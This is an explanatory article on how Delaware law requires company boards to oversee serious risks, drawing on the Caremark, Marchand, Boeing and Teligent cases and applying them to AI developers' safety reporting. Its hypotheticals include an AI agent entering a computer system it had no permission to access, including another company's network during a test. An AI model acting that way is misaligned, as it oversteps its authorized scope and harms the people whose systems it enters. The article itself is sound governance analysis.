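# How company boards must oversee AI safety risks, and when directors may rely on management

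## What does a board do, and what do its directors owe the company?

A board of directors holds final authority over a company on behalf of the shareholders, who elect the directors. The board appoints a chief executive, who runs the business from day to day with the other officers. Together they are called management. In the United States, a company follows the corporate law of the state where it incorporates, even if it operates elsewhere, and many companies, including large AI developers, have chosen Delaware. Under Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". In a large company, the business is managed under the board's direction rather than by the board itself. Directors approve the strategy, hire and fire the chief executive and monitor management's performance, but they don't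 write software or run tests.

Most directors of large American companies are non-executive, meaning they are not part of management. According to Spencer Stuart's *2025 U.S. Board Index* (2025), an annual count by a firm that recruits directors, the average board in the S&P 500 (an index of large listed US companies) has 10.7 directors, of whom 9.2 are "independent", a stock-exchange label for directors without significant ties to the company. On 65% of those boards, only one director is not independent. The British and Irish governance codes, which Euronext's *Irish Code v UK Code Blacklined Copy* (2024) compares line by line, give non-executives the task of challenging management constructively, advising it and holding it to account. American directors describe the same division of labour more crudely as "Noses In, Fingers Out", a phrase repeated in Giunta and Suvanto's *Board Oversight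 of AI*. It means that directors should ask about the company's main risks and leave its operations to the people who run them.

Boards do much of their work in committees. A Delaware board may give a committee of one or more directors nearly all its powers, but not, for example, the power to change the company's bylaws. Most US boards have eight to 12 directors and three to four committees, according to a summary from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*. The usual committees deal with the accounts (the audit committee), executive pay, and the choice of new directors, while a risk or safety committee is an extra. The *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* from Britain's regulator, the FRC, offers advice on risk committees but notes that the British code itself does not call for one.

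### Time and information

Serving on a company's board is a part-time job. According to Spencer Stuart, S&P 500 boards met an average of 7.1 times in 2025, down from 8.1 a decade earlier, and about a third met five times or fewer. The average independent director sits on 2.1 public company boards.

Estimates of how many hours a year directors spend on this work vary by survey. Sikora (2025), in *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, reports more than 300 hours, up from under 250 ten years before, from a poll by the National Association of Corporate Directors. Spencer Stuart's *Director Pulse Survey* (2024) reports 242 hours for directors of public companies and 148 for directors of private ones. An undated edition of the same survey reports 321 and 150, though only 95 directors supplied those figures. Even the highest number is about eight working weeks a year, including travel, for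 everything the company does. The private-company figure is less than half of that, and some AI developers are private. There is also a limit to how far the hours can grow, because, as Sikora points out, a director who spends much more time inside the business invites questions about her independence from it.

Directors are limited even more by information, because nearly everything they read about the company comes from management. EY's *Inside the effective board* (2026) asked just over 100 directors what makes a board effective, and 72% put the quality and flow of information from management among their top three answers. Half of them counted this among their own board's strengths, while 39% put it among the things that most needed improvement. In PwC's *Board effectiveness*, a survey of senior managers, nearly a third thought that management could be more open with the board about key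 risks, and managers have little reason to exaggerate that. Both surveys rely on self-reports and come from firms that sell services to boards, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

The Hoover Institution's *Director Kitchen Cabinets*, a survey of 79 directors, found that many consult a private circle of advisers, some of them paid. These advisers can explain technical terms, but they usually can't see the company's internal test results, which are confidential.

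Among independent directors in the S&P 500, 31% are current or former chief executives and 28% come from finance. Together, these groups make up a larger share of new directors, with 37% from chief executive posts and 27% from finance, according to Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026). Sikora finds that the share of directors who list technology skills in their biographies has risen by only a few percentage points in recent years. JamesDruryPartners, an advisory firm, says that 21% of the boards it follows have a director with explicit AI experience, though this figure comes from a press release and is a rough indication at best. The firm argues that general business judgment serves boards better than narrow technical credentials. Anderson, Thornton and Daum (2025), in *2025 U.S. Board Index*, cite a study in which 63% of directors, but only 43% of chief executives,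 said that the board had expertise matching the company's most pressing issues.

### Loyalty, care and the business judgment rule

Directors are fiduciaries, which means they hold power over other people's property and must use it for those people's benefit. In Delaware, they owe the company and its shareholders two duties. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, sets out both.

The duty of loyalty requires a director to act in good faith for the company's benefit and not for her own. She may not push through a deal that enriches her at the company's expense, or trade on its secrets. She also may not let the company break the law to make money. The duty of loyalty also requires her to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company, which lawyers call the oversight duty. Giunta and Suvanto instead treat oversight as part of the duty of care. This matters because Delaware lets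 companies forgive breaches of care but not breaches of loyalty.

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. They must read what is material to the decision, though not everything, and must do so critically rather than blindly accept management's account. When a shareholder claims that directors breached this duty, a court looks at what was in their papers, how long they had to read them, how hard they questioned the contents and whether they took expert advice. The court then decides whether the directors were grossly negligent, meaning that they departed drastically from what a careful person in their position would do. This test is much laxer than one of ordinary carelessness. Directors also have some protection when they rely in good faith on officers and experts.

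The business judgment rule affects how courts apply both duties. A court presumes that directors decided in good faith and with due care, so long as most of them had no personal interest in the outcome, and it will not second-guess such a decision even if it turned out badly. If most of the board did have a conflict, the presumption may not apply, and the directors may then have to show that the deal was entirely fair to the company. The oversight duty covers boards that never considered a danger at all, because they made no decision for the rule to protect.

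### Careless but not liable

Two more pieces of machinery decide whether a director ever pays for a mistake.

A derivative suit is a lawsuit that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, often against its directors. The law allows shareholders to do this because directors who have harmed the company are unlikely to make it sue them. Since the claim belongs to the company, any damages go to the company and not to the shareholder.

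Exculpation is a clause in the company's charter that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Delaware's legislature first allowed such clauses in the mid-1980s. *Cooking Caremark*, a law review article, recounts that a court decision against directors, *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, had helped cause a perceived crisis in the market for directors' insurance, and that exculpation clauses then became ubiquitous. Under Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code, no clause can excuse disloyalty, acts in bad faith, knowing violations of law or an improper personal benefit. Senior officers get less protection than directors because a charter cannot exculpate an officer in a derivative suit. A chief executive who through gross negligence gives the board a wrong account of a safety test may therefore owe the company damages, even if an exculpation clause protects the directors who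 carelessly believed him.

Together, these rules leave a wide gap between how directors ought to behave and what a court will make them pay damages for. In an invented example, a director of an AI company, a retired banker with no personal stake in the matter, receives a 90-page safety report four days before the board votes on releasing a new model. She reads only the two-page summary, asks nothing at the meeting and votes yes. On page 61, the testers had written that they ran out of time before they could check whether the model helps with one kind of cyberattack. Criminals then use the model for that kind of attack, and the company pays a large settlement.

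She did her job badly, but she will almost certainly not have to pay damages. A shareholder would have to bring a derivative suit and overcome the business judgment rule by showing gross negligence, and even then she would owe no damages if the charter has the usual exculpation clause. If she had read page 61, understood that her duty required her to act on it, and done nothing, a court could find bad faith, and no charter clause would protect her from damages for that.

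Lawyers distinguish the standard of conduct, which directors are supposed to meet, from the standard of review, which courts apply when judging them. *The Divergence of Standards of Conduct and Standards of Review* (Eisenberg, 1993) examined why the two differ across corporate law, and Delaware judges now use the distinction openly. In *In re Trados* (2013), Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster wrote that the standard of review is in every situation "more forgiving of directors" than the standard of conduct.

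*Trados* itself shows that a court can find serious fault with how directors acted and still not hold them liable. The board of a translation-software company approved its sale for $60 million, and the holders of common stock received nothing. The chief executive testified that the board had discussed his business plan for fifteen minutes, and the venture-capital directors could not recall considering it. Shearman & Sterling's note *In re Trados Directors Dodge a Bullet* (2013) describes an opinion that recounts an extremely deficient process in unflattering detail and then finds for the directors, much as the courts had done in an earlier dispute over Disney's board. The *Trados* shareholder sued over loyalty, so this is not quite the banker's case, but the outcome for the directors was the same.

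Not everyone accepts the theory. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Three Fiduciaries of Delaware Corporate Law* (2020), which attributes an error to Eisenberg, calls the divergence "ostensible" and notes that it would set corporate law apart from the rest of fiduciary law, and from law in general. The usual defence, which *The Delaware Way* makes, is practical: sensible shareholders want directors to take risks, and directors who feared a lawsuit after every failure would take too few. This argument is reasonable for shareholders, who chose to invest and can spread their money over many companies. It is weaker for someone outside the company who is injured by a dangerous product. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors do not owe their duties to that person, and her safety counts to the extent that it affects the company's legal obligations or long-term value.

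### AI safety risks, and why a board has trouble seeing them

For a board, an AI safety risk is the chance that the company's AI systems injure people or do serious damage in the world. This does not include purely commercial failures. Giunta and Suvanto list among AI's mishaps an online property marketplace that wrote off more than $300 million after its home-buying algorithm went wrong, but the danger there was to the company's own money.

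Some of the risk comes from dangerous capabilities, which are things a model can do that could cause grave harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. Another risk is misuse, where a person uses a model to cause harm, often without needing any unusual capability. Giunta and Suvanto mention official warnings about fraudsters who use fake audio and video to sell bogus investments. A model can also cause trouble without anyone intending it, by acting outside its authorized scope. For example, an AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, might have permission to test one system but get into another. Models can also harm users and the people they deal with, and Giunta and Suvanto give two real examples. A New York City chatbot told small businesses that they could legally fire workers who complained of sexual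 harassment, and an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to pick out patients for extra care was far less likely to identify Black patients. A single incident can belong to several of these categories.

A director needs more help to interpret the result of an evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, than to understand a report of bacteria in a food plant. Suppose the board hears that a new model succeeded in 4 of 50 hacking exercises. Whether this is reassuring depends on how hard the exercises were, how many attempts the model had at each, whether the testers gave it the tools a real attacker would have, and whether they had switched off its safeguards. A former finance chief who would quickly spot a strange revenue figure may not know to ask about any of this.

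Unlike a past year's revenue figure, test results also go out of date. When a model passes a test, a director learns rather little about its successor, or even about the same model once engineers connect it to new tools. A board that meets about seven times a year, as is usual, may review a model only once before release, or not at all. One director told EY's interviewers that "director obsolescence" would be the biggest challenge for boards over the next five years.

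The hardest problem is that the company that built the model typically also chooses the safety tests, runs them and writes the summary, and managers who want to release the product decide how much of it the board sees. The board can therefore get too favourable a picture even if nobody lies. A listed company's annual accounts reach the board with an outside auditor's opinion, but a safety result may come with no independent opinion.

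Giunta and Suvanto think a board can go wrong under these conditions by engaging too little to learn anything, or by going so far into the detail that it starts doing management's job. Directors mostly ask for more education. In the EY survey, 63% wanted their colleagues to learn about AI and other new technologies, and 51% wanted them to challenge management more effectively. Bafus, Bell and Grasso, in *AI in the Boardroom*, suggest that AI tools might help directors depend less on management for information, provided that the board keeps confidential material safe. Both ideas seem sensible, but even a director who understands evaluations perfectly and has a good AI model to help her read them can only judge the ones she receives.

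## What must a board set up so that safety risks reach it?

Because managers control most of what directors see, Delaware law requires directors to try in good faith to have a system that brings the company's serious risks to them. The rule comes from *In re Caremark*, a 1996 decision about a health-care company, and lawyers call a suit over failed oversight a Caremark claim. Later courts worked out what the system needs mostly in cases about companies that allegedly had none, including an ice-cream maker, an aircraft manufacturer and a small drug company.

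### Two ways to fail

McCormick (2025) retraces the whole line of cases in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*. She is the chancellor, or chief judge, of the Court of Chancery, which tries Delaware's corporate disputes. She recounts that the *Caremark* court set a fairly demanding standard for a good system, which should give senior managers and the board enough timely and accurate information to judge both whether the company obeys the law and how the business is doing. But the court was much more lenient about when directors would be liable for not having such a system. Only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would show a lack of good faith, and the court's example was a board that never attempted to set up a reasonable system.

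Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a derivative suit on behalf of the bank holding company AmSouth, the Delaware Supreme Court turned this into a test with two grounds for liability. Directors can be liable if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", which lawyers call an information-systems claim. They can also be liable if they had a system but consciously failed to monitor what it produced, and so never learned of problems that needed their attention. Lawyers call this a red-flags claim. In either case, the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their duty. Judges in later cases have read "utterly" as deliberately extreme language that sets a high bar.

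Meson, a corporate lawyer at an investment bank, points out that an exculpation clause does not block a claim that meets this standard, because *Stone* based the oversight duty on loyalty rather than care.

If a board sets up a safety committee but gives it a mediocre reporting template, the directors are very unlikely to be held liable for missing a danger that a better template would have revealed. Directors who never considered how they would hear about dangers face a greater legal risk, even if their managers are more competent. A plaintiff would have difficulty proving what those directors knew, however, because people seldom record that they are neglecting their duty.

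### What Blue Bell's board lacked

Early in 2015, Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest ice-cream makers in the United States, had an outbreak of listeria bacteria that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut down production at all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

A shareholder, Jack Marchand, sued the directors. Management had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but they allegedly never reached the board. According to VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a short brief for law students, Marchand had inspected the company's records and said the board's minutes for that year never mentioned the reports.

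The trial court had plausible reasons for dismissing the case. According to McCormick, Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, written procedures for handling consumer complaints, and an independent safety auditor, and its chief executive and head of plant operations reported regularly to the board. The trial judge thought Marchand's real complaint was that these controls had worked badly, and *Caremark* doesn't make directors liable for that.

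The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in an opinion by Chief Justice Leo Strine (Atkins and Lockwood, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). Nearly everything on the trial judge's list belonged to management. The court accepted that Blue Bell "nominally complied with FDA regulations" (the FDA is the federal food and drug regulator), according to a summary on the legal-news site JD Supra. But according to Marchand, no board committee oversaw food safety, and the full board had no process for dealing with it. Managers reported to the board about operations but raised food safety only when they saw fit. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019) interprets the opinion to mean that a board that delegates compliance entirely to management may have failed in its own duty.

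The court's requirement is modest. Directors have wide discretion to design a system that suits their industry and resources, but they "must make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to have one at board level. It seems a committee or regular discussion by the full board would have been a start.

*Marchand* also made it easier to prove what directors knew. Anyone on the board of an ice-cream company knows that contaminated ice cream can kill customers and close the business. If the directors made no effort to stay informed about that danger, a court can infer that they knew they were neglecting it. The inference would be much weaker for an obscure risk in a minor part of the business.

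That is why courts speak of mission-critical risks, which are so central to the company's business that the board itself must monitor them. A reasonable system has to cover at least these risks, which vary by company. Meson's examples are monitoring money-laundering at a bank and moderating content at a social-media platform. *Marchand* also used the phrase "central compliance risks", which is not quite the same. McCormick cites another judge's view that every mission-critical risk can fairly count as a central compliance risk, though some central compliance risks may not be mission-critical. Whether either phrase covers a danger that breaks no law is a separate dispute.

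### What Boeing's board lacked

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 and killed hundreds of people. Shareholders sued on the company's behalf, and in September 2021 the Court of Chancery let their oversight claims proceed because it found that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety and that the board received no regular safety reports (Debevoise, *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims*, 2026).

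A board can discuss a subject often without ever arranging to hear about its dangers. Boeing was far larger than Blue Bell, and its directors had surely thought about crashes, but shareholders alleged that they had a misplaced focus on rapid production, according to a JD Supra note on the settlement. A board that asks at every meeting how many aircraft left the factory may still learn little about safety unless somebody is required to report on it.

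The directors also had a warning, because widespread press reports on the 2018 crash and its causes reached the board. The board's minutes show that it discussed the crash and decided against an internal investigation. The court therefore accepted a red-flags claim as well as the claim about the missing system.

The 2021 decision established only that the shareholders' case could proceed, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's specific factual allegations are true. The parties then settled for $237.5 million without a trial. In August 2026 the same court dismissed a later set of claims against Boeing's directors and officers (Cohen, Weiden and colleagues, *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*).

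### Why Teligent's occasional reports were not enough

Blue Bell and Boeing leave open what happens if management does tell the board about some problems. The Teligent case, *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, deals with that question.

Teligent made generic skin creams and injectable drugs in New Jersey. It needed the FDA's approval to sell them, and the agency refuses approval to companies that break its manufacturing rules. Teligent filed for bankruptcy in October 2021, and a court-appointed administrator is now suing former directors and officers in the company's name. Because the company itself is the plaintiff, the case avoids a requirement that stops many derivative suits, in which a shareholder must normally ask the board to sue first or show why the directors could not consider the request impartially. The administrator could also use emails between managers when he wrote his complaint.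 The following account is his, and no court has yet tested it at trial.

In September 2016, FDA inspectors visited Teligent's main laboratory unannounced, and the agency then sent a letter listing five problems. The board met less than a week later. Before the meeting, chief executive Jason Grenfell-Gardner noticed that the slides didn't mention the inspection and suggested that they probably should. Stephen Richardson, the chief scientific officer, thought they needed to advise the board, but not in formal slides, which would imply they already knew what they were going to do. He added that the two of them had to be "aligned on what we say". Neither the final slides nor the minutes mentioned the inspection.

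The first sign of a board discussion comes from November 2017, almost 14 months later and after a second bad inspection. Grenfell-Gardner told the directors about the inspection and said he didn't expect it to affect future approvals. In 2019 the inspectors listed ten potential violations, many of them repeats. That September the FDA classed the site as unacceptable, and in November it sent a formal warning that Teligent's products were "adulterated", a legal term for drugs from a plant that breaks the manufacturing rules. The FDA listed 15 potential violations after another inspection in 2021, and Teligent went bankrupt six weeks later.

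The board's audit committee met 30 times between 2017 and 2021, but the minutes contain no mention of the FDA's rules because the committee dealt only with securities regulation. In 2018 a former finance chief sent her successor, Damian Finio, a law firm's draft of a broader charter for the committee and suggested that Teligent adopt it, but Finio did nothing about it.

The company took some steps in response to the regulator. It hired one consultant to revise its procedures and run a mock inspection, and later another to help fix the problems. But the board allegedly never invited the first consultant to a meeting or supervised its work, so the directors missed an easy chance to hear from someone other than the chief executive.

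McCormick compared Teligent with Blue Bell. Both were in heavily regulated industries, and neither had a committee for its central risk or a rule requiring management to report on it. Teligent also lacked a system for training employees in the FDA's rules. She called this "about as close to an utter failure as it gets" and allowed the information-systems claim to proceed.

The directors argued that they couldn't have failed utterly, since they knew about the inspections and the letters. They also said emails showed that management had told them about the 2016 letter, even though the minutes didn't record it. McCormick replied that this would show only that management could tell the board about particular problems at particular times, not that the board had adopted a system. A board hasn't met the minimum if managers may decide whether to report on a central risk.

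Even when directors get some of the news, it matters whether reporting is compulsory, because that affects what they can infer from silence. If a safety report is required every quarter, an officer who leaves out an inspection has broken a rule, and directors can reasonably read a clean report as a statement that nothing serious happened. With optional reports, they can't tell whether nothing went wrong or nobody told them. Optional reporting is also least reliable when things are going badly, because managers then have the most reason to wait until they have a plan. Richardson's objection to the slides is a good example, and it needn't have been sinister, since many people would rather not show a board a problem before they have worked out a solution.

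Some of the emails are harder to excuse. Before the 2019 inspection, Grenfell-Gardner asked a plant manager about closing a dilapidated area where the company mixed drugs, writing that he would almost prefer to wall it off. The manager replied, "We don't have enough lipstick for that pig."

Other employees tried to raise concerns. In May 2019 the head of quality asked Grenfell-Gardner and Richardson to buy pocket guides to the FDA's manufacturing rules, because some employees said they had never seen them. A training manager wrote in the same exchange that she had fought for thorough training and lost. McCormick describes no way for either of them to take the matter past those executives. She counted the lack of training among Teligent's failings but did not rule that a board must have a channel for employees' complaints. Still, such a channel would have given the directors a source of information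 that the chief executive did not control.

The defendants are still contesting the facts. In 2026 they asked for permission to seek judgment without a trial, arguing that the administrator's own documents prove there was a reporting system. In a letter opinion in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, McCormick (2026) gave permission only on the question of whether the administrator had sued too late. She was "far from convinced" that the other questions could be decided without a trial.

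### The board that knew too little

The administrator had also brought a red-flags claim, alleging that Teligent's directors had learned of the FDA's letters and consciously ignored them. McCormick dismissed it. She reasoned that a red flag counts only if directors can see it and recognise it as a warning, and Teligent's managers had decided what to tell the board and how to describe it. The allegations suggested to her that the directors did not understand how bad things were. The company's public filings also suggested this, since the board authorised them and they gave no hint that compliance was getting worse. Two annual reports described the plant as compliant.

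When information doesn't reach the board, directors are more exposed to the claim that they had no reporting system, but it is harder to show that they ignored what they knew. McCormick notes that the two claims usually conflict because evidence that the board ignored warnings it received makes it harder to argue that no reporting system existed.

Her treatment of the 2019 letter seems generous to the directors, since by the administrator's account they heard about it. Drug company directors who learn that the FDA has sent a formal warning don't need management to tell them it is serious, and they can ask to read it. But the administrator had managers' emails but not the directors', so he had little evidence of what the directors had heard or understood.

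Three earlier cases show how plaintiffs can get around this problem. At Clovis Oncology, a board committee was specifically responsible for regulatory compliance, and the board reviewed detailed information about a drug trial at every meeting, which made it easy to infer what the directors knew. In *Teamsters v. Chou*, the warnings were a former employee's lawsuit and a Justice Department subpoena, both of which the board had disclosed in filings to the securities regulator. At Boeing, the warning was a plane crash reported in the news. The Boeing shareholders could pursue both claims at once because the board had no safety reporting system but could learn of the crash without one.

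A board that arranges to hear nothing about a mission-critical risk exposes its directors to an information-systems claim, which is meant for that kind of failure. The more worrying case is where a board has a committee and a quarterly report, but management writes the report so blandly that it never contains a red flag. Such a board has plainly not failed "utterly", even though it knows little about the risk.

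It is unclear how far courts will go to close that gap. McCormick says that a judge must look for some signs that a system works, beyond the fact that it exists, since otherwise the minimum would be an illusion. She cites decisions in which an audit committee and an outside auditor did not protect directors from a claim. But the more a court asks about effectiveness, the closer it comes to the theory the trial judge rejected in *Marchand*, which was that directors are liable because their controls failed. For now, a plaintiff probably has to show that the system was close to useless and that the directors knew it.

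### The officers' duty to report upward

If directors are not liable because managers failed to inform them, the managers may be liable instead. The Court of Chancery held in *In re McDonald's* (2023) that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. It reasoned that directors can receive relevant and timely information only if officers have it, so officers must make a good-faith effort to set up systems that collect it. An officer who finds a red flag must either address it or report it to a more senior officer or the board.

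The duty usually covers only an officer's own area. For example, the chief financial officer, not the head of sales, has to see to financial reporting systems. In the Teligent case, McCormick let a red-flags claim proceed against Grenfell-Gardner and Richardson, who allegedly knew about the FDA's findings and didn't pass them on. The administrator said Finio, the finance chief, had led the board to expect a bill of perhaps $2 million for the second consultant and had not reported that it came to an estimated $3.3 million. McCormick dismissed the claims against him because FDA compliance wasn't really a finance chief's job and it was not clear what harm his silence had done.

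She also dismissed a claim that the officers had breached their duty of care, because it was in essence an oversight claim, and officers, like directors, are liable for oversight failures only if they acted in bad faith. A chief executive who carelessly fails to pass on a bad test result may therefore owe no damages if the court sees the case as one about oversight, even though a charter can't exculpate him in a derivative suit.

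An officer's responsibility is limited to their own area, so if nobody's job clearly includes a certain danger, each officer can say that it belonged to somebody else. A board can prevent this by writing down who is responsible for what.

### What this could mean for a frontier developer

These cases concern ice cream, aircraft and drugs. Applying them to a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, is an inference, and no court has required the details suggested below. The suggestions assume that the dangers of the company's models are mission-critical. Meson, who writes about companies that use AI rather than train frontier models, argues that the duty is procedural, so directors needn't know how a language model works but must make a good-faith effort to supervise how the company relies on it. The same should hold for a developer's board, which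 can decide who must report to it, and on what, without being able to run an evaluation itself.

The board would assign safety to a committee or to the full board, and put it on the agenda of every regular meeting. It would then adopt a written rule like the following.

| What the board receives | Who reports it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results, including failed and unfinished tests | The officer in charge of evaluations | Every regular meeting, and before each major release |
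| Incidents and near misses, with the state of repairs | The officer in charge of security and deployment | Every regular meeting |
| Letters from regulators and findings of external evaluators, in full | The general counsel (the company's chief lawyer) | Next meeting, or at once if they describe a serious failure |
| Employees' safety complaints | Someone outside the line of management that the complaint concerns | Every regular meeting, or at once if the complaint accuses a senior officer |

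The first officer should report to the directors in person. If her results go through the chief executive, he can leave them out of the slides, as Teligent's executives allegedly did. He can add his own view, but he shouldn't be able to remove hers. Naming her in the rule also makes it hard for her to say later that the results were outside her area.

The rule should also require the report's summary to list the tests that the company didn't finish and the results that came close to a threshold in its safety framework (the company's published rules on dangerous capabilities). A director who reads only the summary, like the banker in the earlier example, would then see them, though she might not ask good questions about them.

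Reporting at every regular meeting is a reasonable minimum, but a company may finish training a model and release it between two meetings. The table therefore has evaluation results reported for releases as well as on a regular schedule. A release that gives an existing model significant new tools should also trigger a report.

Some events can't wait for any meeting. A sensible list of triggers might include:

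- a model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold in the safety framework
- a model gets into a computer system that it had no permission to enter
- someone dies or suffers serious injury, and the company's model may have contributed
- an outsider steals a model, or an important safeguard stops working
- management wants to release a model over the objection of the officer in charge of evaluations

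For these events, the officer might have 24 hours to tell the chair of the committee, even if she doesn't yet know the cause. The exact number of hours is arbitrary, but the deadline should start when she learns of the event, not when management has agreed on an explanation. For example, engineers might discover on a Tuesday that an AI agent broke into another company's network during a test, with the next board meeting seven weeks away. Under the rule, the chair would hear by Wednesday that it happened, that nobody knows why and that the test has stopped. The chair could then call a meeting or ask for another report on Friday. Without the rule, the board might first hear of it seven weeks later, as a problem that management says it has solved.

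The law almost certainly requires less than all this. The legal minimum is to try, and a board that adopted half of these measures in good faith would have done that. But a reporting rule can fail without the directors noticing, so once or twice a year the committee could compare the company's internal incident log with what reached the board. If a serious incident is in the log but not in the board's papers, the reporting system has a gap, and the minutes should record what the directors did about it.

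## Does the duty cover AI risks that break no law?

Blue Bell and Boeing both operated under detailed federal safety rules, so directors who ignored safety were also ignoring whether the company obeyed the law. A frontier developer has far fewer such rules. Suppose criminals use its model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the developer has violated no statute. It is unsettled whether the directors can be held liable under Delaware law for never having asked about that danger, even if they knew it was mission-critical.

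### Breaking the law and taking a risk

Delaware directors may not choose to break the law, even if that would make the company money. Delaware courts define bad faith to include acting "with the intent to violate applicable positive law", which means statutes, regulations and other binding rules. Directors who decide to skip a safety inspection because the fine is cheaper have acted in bad faith.

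The coal company Massey Energy became the standard example after an explosion in one of its West Virginia mines killed 29 people in 2010. Shareholders alleged that the directors had knowingly let managers put production ahead of mine-safety law. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), Leo Strine, who later wrote the *Marchand* opinion, refused to block the sale of the company but thought the claim against the directors would probably survive a motion to dismiss. He reasoned that nobody can be loyal to a Delaware company by knowingly making it profit from breaking the law. This was a preliminary view of allegations, but under his reasoning directors could not defend the shortcuts by showing that they were profitable.

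Directors have much more freedom with business risk, the chance that a lawful decision turns out badly. The Delaware courts explained why in *In re Citigroup* (2009), a case about the bank's huge losses on subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit). Shareholders said the directors had ignored red flags such as falling house prices, rising foreclosures and the bankruptcies of other lenders. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims. A Citigroup board committee that dealt with risk had met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007, and the supposed red flags were mostly public news about the economy, none of which pointed to wrongdoing inside the bank.

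Chandler thought courts were badly placed to judge such decisions. A bank earns money by taking risks, so a heavy loss may come from a foolish bet or from bad luck on a sensible one, and a judge who already knows the result can hardly tell which. He asked in a footnote why, if directors were liable for failing to foresee the crash, they would not also be liable for failing to make money from it. He contrasted Citigroup with the insurer AIG, where executives had allegedly presided over pervasive fraud. Directors must have a system that would alert them to fraud or crime, he wrote, but a similar duty to monitor business risk would be "fundamentally different". He allowed that a shareholder might still win a claim over business risk on some set of facts.

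These reasons apply better to a bank's investments than to a danger to strangers. Citigroup's shareholders stood to gain if the mortgages paid off, but a hospital patient gets no share of the profit when a developer risks her safety. Still, Chandler distinguished wrongdoing from business risk, not injuries from financial losses, and a lawful but deadly risk doesn't fit neatly into either of his categories.

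### What SolarWinds left open

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022) is a closer parallel to AI because it is about dangerous software. SolarWinds sold programs that companies and government agencies used to manage their computer systems. Hackers, who were Russian according to the complaint, hid malicious code in its updates, and SolarWinds said the attack affected up to 18,000 customers. The company discovered the attack in December 2020, and its shares lost almost 40% of their value.

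According to the shareholders, the board had done very little about cybersecurity. The full board never discussed it between October 2018, when the company listed its shares, and the attack. One committee was briefed once, in February 2019, and learned that the company had used its incident-response process 94 times the year before. The slides included a tentative plan for another discussion in a later January, but nobody scheduled it. The company had also been using the password "solarwinds123", which an outsider pointed out to its technical staff in November 2019.

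Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock still dismissed the case. He agreed that cybersecurity is "mission critical" for companies that provide services online, but the shareholders had identified no law that SolarWinds broke. The federal securities regulator's guidance on cybersecurity covered what companies disclose to investors, not how they secure their software, and the New York Stock Exchange's guide for directors wasn't binding. Two committees were responsible for cybersecurity, so the board had at least a minimal reporting system. The warnings that reached the directors were too weak to imply bad faith.

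Glasscock also doubted that the board's conduct was closely enough linked to the harm, because the harm came about through the acts of criminals. The judge in an earlier case, over a data theft at the hotel company Marriott, had likewise said that Marriott was the victim of an illegal act and not its perpetrator.

He did not decide whether the oversight duty ever covers business risk. He wrote that it was possible "to envision an extreme hypothetical" in which directors who acted in bad faith would be liable, but he didn't describe one. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in May 2023 for the reasons he gave, so the question is still open.

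### On which side does AI safety fall?

One answer is that safety is mission-critical for a frontier developer whatever the statutes require. Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, an essay for business leaders, derives a test from the SolarWinds case. A risk that breaks no law may still be mission-critical if the company depends heavily on the thing at risk, the risk is everywhere, and non-binding guidance indicates that companies should act on it. The essay suggests that AI might be Glasscock's extreme hypothetical, but this confuses whether a risk is mission-critical with whether directors could be liable for it. Glasscock readily called cybersecurity mission-critical, and he raised the hypothetical when he asked about liability.

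A better argument for the duty is that Chandler's worry about hindsight applies mostly to decisions. A court has to second-guess the board to decide whether it took too much risk, but not to decide whether the directors arranged to hear about the risk at all. For example, it needs to know whether the directors tried to get the results of a model's hacking tests, not how many the model should pass. Chandler was sceptical of any duty to monitor business risk, but he did not have to deal with a board that had set up nothing, because Citigroup's committee met about once a month.

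The other answer is that an oversight claim fails when no legal rule covers the risk. Its supporters can note that Glasscock found no Delaware case that had imposed oversight liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk. They can also argue that bad faith, which the claim requires, is much easier to prove when a statute sets out what the company must do. Without a statute, a director can honestly say she thought managers were handling the danger, along with many others.

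Some lawyers treat this answer as settled law. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Chancery Court Rejects Caremark Liability for Failure to Oversee Cybersecurity Risk* (2022) states in its headline that courts review the oversight of business risk under the business judgment rule, even if the risk is mission-critical. Eichenberger, Rotenberg and Sabatier, in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for company directors, read the decision to mean that a failure to oversee ordinary business risk is actionable only if it violates positive law. Both go further than Glasscock, who wrote that he did not need to resolve the question. Eichenberger and colleagues add that AI may present more than a business risk, and they look to the Boeing case for what the duty would then require.

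Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes the code or training procedures that produce its successors. The post concedes that no court has yet held the safety of such systems to be mission-critical. To keep safety out of the business-risk category, it advises a company's chief lawyer to present it to the board as a compliance and safety obligation, never as an efficiency project. That description alone probably won't persuade a judge who is looking for a broken law. But the post also describes a situation that might, in which directors are warned that specific design choices will make a system impossible to monitor and go ahead without requiring controls. The warning would be good evidence of what the directors knew.

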